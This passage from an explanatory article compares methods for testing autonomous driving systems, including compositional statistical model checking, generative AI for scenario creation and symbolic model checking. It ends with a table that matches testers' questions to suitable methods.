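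Pomalapally and colleagues compared the method with ordinary simulation of complete routes across all 28 combinations of seven routes and four requirements. With 1,000 recordings per piece of road or per route, the two sets of estimates differed by 0.039 on average. In the worst case, the estimated probability was 0.31 from complete routes and 0.43 from the separate pieces. They attribute this error to a poor match between the state in which a car leaves one piece of road and the states in which tests of the next piece began.

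In a second experiment, both methods had 15 minutes to generate runs. The new method produced 14.6 times as many recordings on average, and its estimates were closer to its own earlier results, with a mean deviation of 0.029 compared with 0.039 for complete routes. Because each method was compared only with itself, these deviations measure how quickly the estimates settle, not how accurate they are. When both methods had the same total computing time for a single route, the deviations were nearly equal (0.038 and 0.039). The new method is therefore worthwhile for a team with many routes made from the same pieces, but not for a team with only one route.

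The method could estimate the result of two successive cut-ins from separate recordings of each, provided that some recordings of the second begin with the ego vehicle already close behind another car. It cannot do this for simultaneous cut-ins, because the two manoeuvres overlap in time. It also assumes that the controller's decisions depend only on the current state, so it may be inaccurate for a controller that also uses earlier camera images.

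### Asking a learned model for scenarios

Generative AI produces scenarios without a symbolic model or a hand-written program. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies that use it to create, alter, reconstruct or interpret test scenarios. A language model can turn a sentence such as "two cars cut in from both sides on a rainy night" into a scenario script. Other generators learn from recorded traffic and produce new vehicle movements. Some systems use reinforcement learning to train the surrounding cars to cause dangerous situations.

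A language model would probably be the quickest way to get a first script for the double cut-in. A generator trained on recorded traffic might produce very few examples, because the manoeuvre is rare. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note this shortage of rare, dangerous events in driving data in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They also warn that scenarios written by language models can make sense as text but contain movements that no vehicle could perform. Song and colleagues likewise report poor results for situations uncommon in the training data.

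Most of the studies in these surveys used models that are now outdated, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But better models would not make the quality of scenarios easier to measure. Zhou and colleagues found no standard way to measure it, so testers cannot easily tell which generator is best. A large set of generated scenarios also comes without a list of what it should include, so omissions are hard to notice.

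Learned models are more useful for suggesting what to test. An engineer could use one to propose unusual traffic situations, write the plausible ones as predicates and use the model checker to determine which are possible. A runtime monitor can check a run in the same way as a VIVAS run, whatever produced the script.

### When a symbolic model is worth the effort

Model checking works best when the order of events matters and there are many combinations to test. One highway model is enough for all 4,096 scenarios, and afterwards the tester can list which of the chosen situations happened and which did not. For ten scenarios, scripting them by hand or in Scenic would almost certainly take less work than writing and debugging an SMV model.

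The witness traces do not show how likely a situation is, and the search does not look for the most dangerous speeds or distances. A team that needs this information can run other methods after the model checker. Goyal and colleagues suggest combining their scenarios with different techniques for choosing trajectories and parameters. Their Scenic prototype could be a starting point, although its ego follows simple physics and contains no AI.

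For the double cut-in, nuXmv would first find a trace with a possible order and timing of the moves. An engineer could turn that trace into a Scenic program with a range around each speed and distance, and VerifAI could search those ranges for a crash. Because the search favours dangerous values, the team would then need new runs with values drawn from recorded traffic to estimate how often the crash happens.

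*IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026) combines methods throughout the development of a ground robot. Model checkers and Lean verify models of its components, simulation campaigns estimate failure rates where such models are impractical, and monitors check the finished robot for violations. A design has to pass all of these checks. Because the proofs, simulations and monitors refer to the same system model, engineers can trace each result to the requirement it supports.

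A smaller team will usually have to start with one method, and its most urgent question should determine which:

| The tester's question | Method | What the team has to supply | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which situations on a long list does the system handle? | Symbolic model checking (VIVAS) | A symbolic model and a list of situations | A verdict for each run in which a listed situation happened |
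| How badly can one known scenario go wrong? | Falsification (Scenic with VerifAI) | A scenario program and a score | A failing run with its exact inputs, or very little if the search finds none |
| What could this traffic description look like in a simulator? | Constraint solving (RoadLogic, TSC2CARLA) | A description in OpenSCENARIO DSL or a Traffic Sequence Chart | Examples that match the description |
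| Does the system work in many different layouts? | Constrained random generation (TAF) | A data model with constraints | Results for a varied sample of layouts |
| Can any sequence of faults in a finite set cause a failure? | Exhaustive simulation (Mancini and colleagues) | Rules for the faults, a deterministic system and a simulator that can save its state | A pass for the whole set, or a sequence that causes a failure |
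| How often does the system fail? | Statistical model checking, with ScenicProver if some components have guarantees | A probability distribution for the inputs, and contracts for ScenicProver | A bound on the failure probability at a stated confidence |
| How often does it fail on many routes made of the same pieces? | Compositional statistical model checking | Recordings of each piece with varied starting states | Estimates that are reliable only where the pieces fit together |
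| Which situations has the team overlooked? | Generative AI | A written request or recorded traffic | Ideas for the list, which still need checking |
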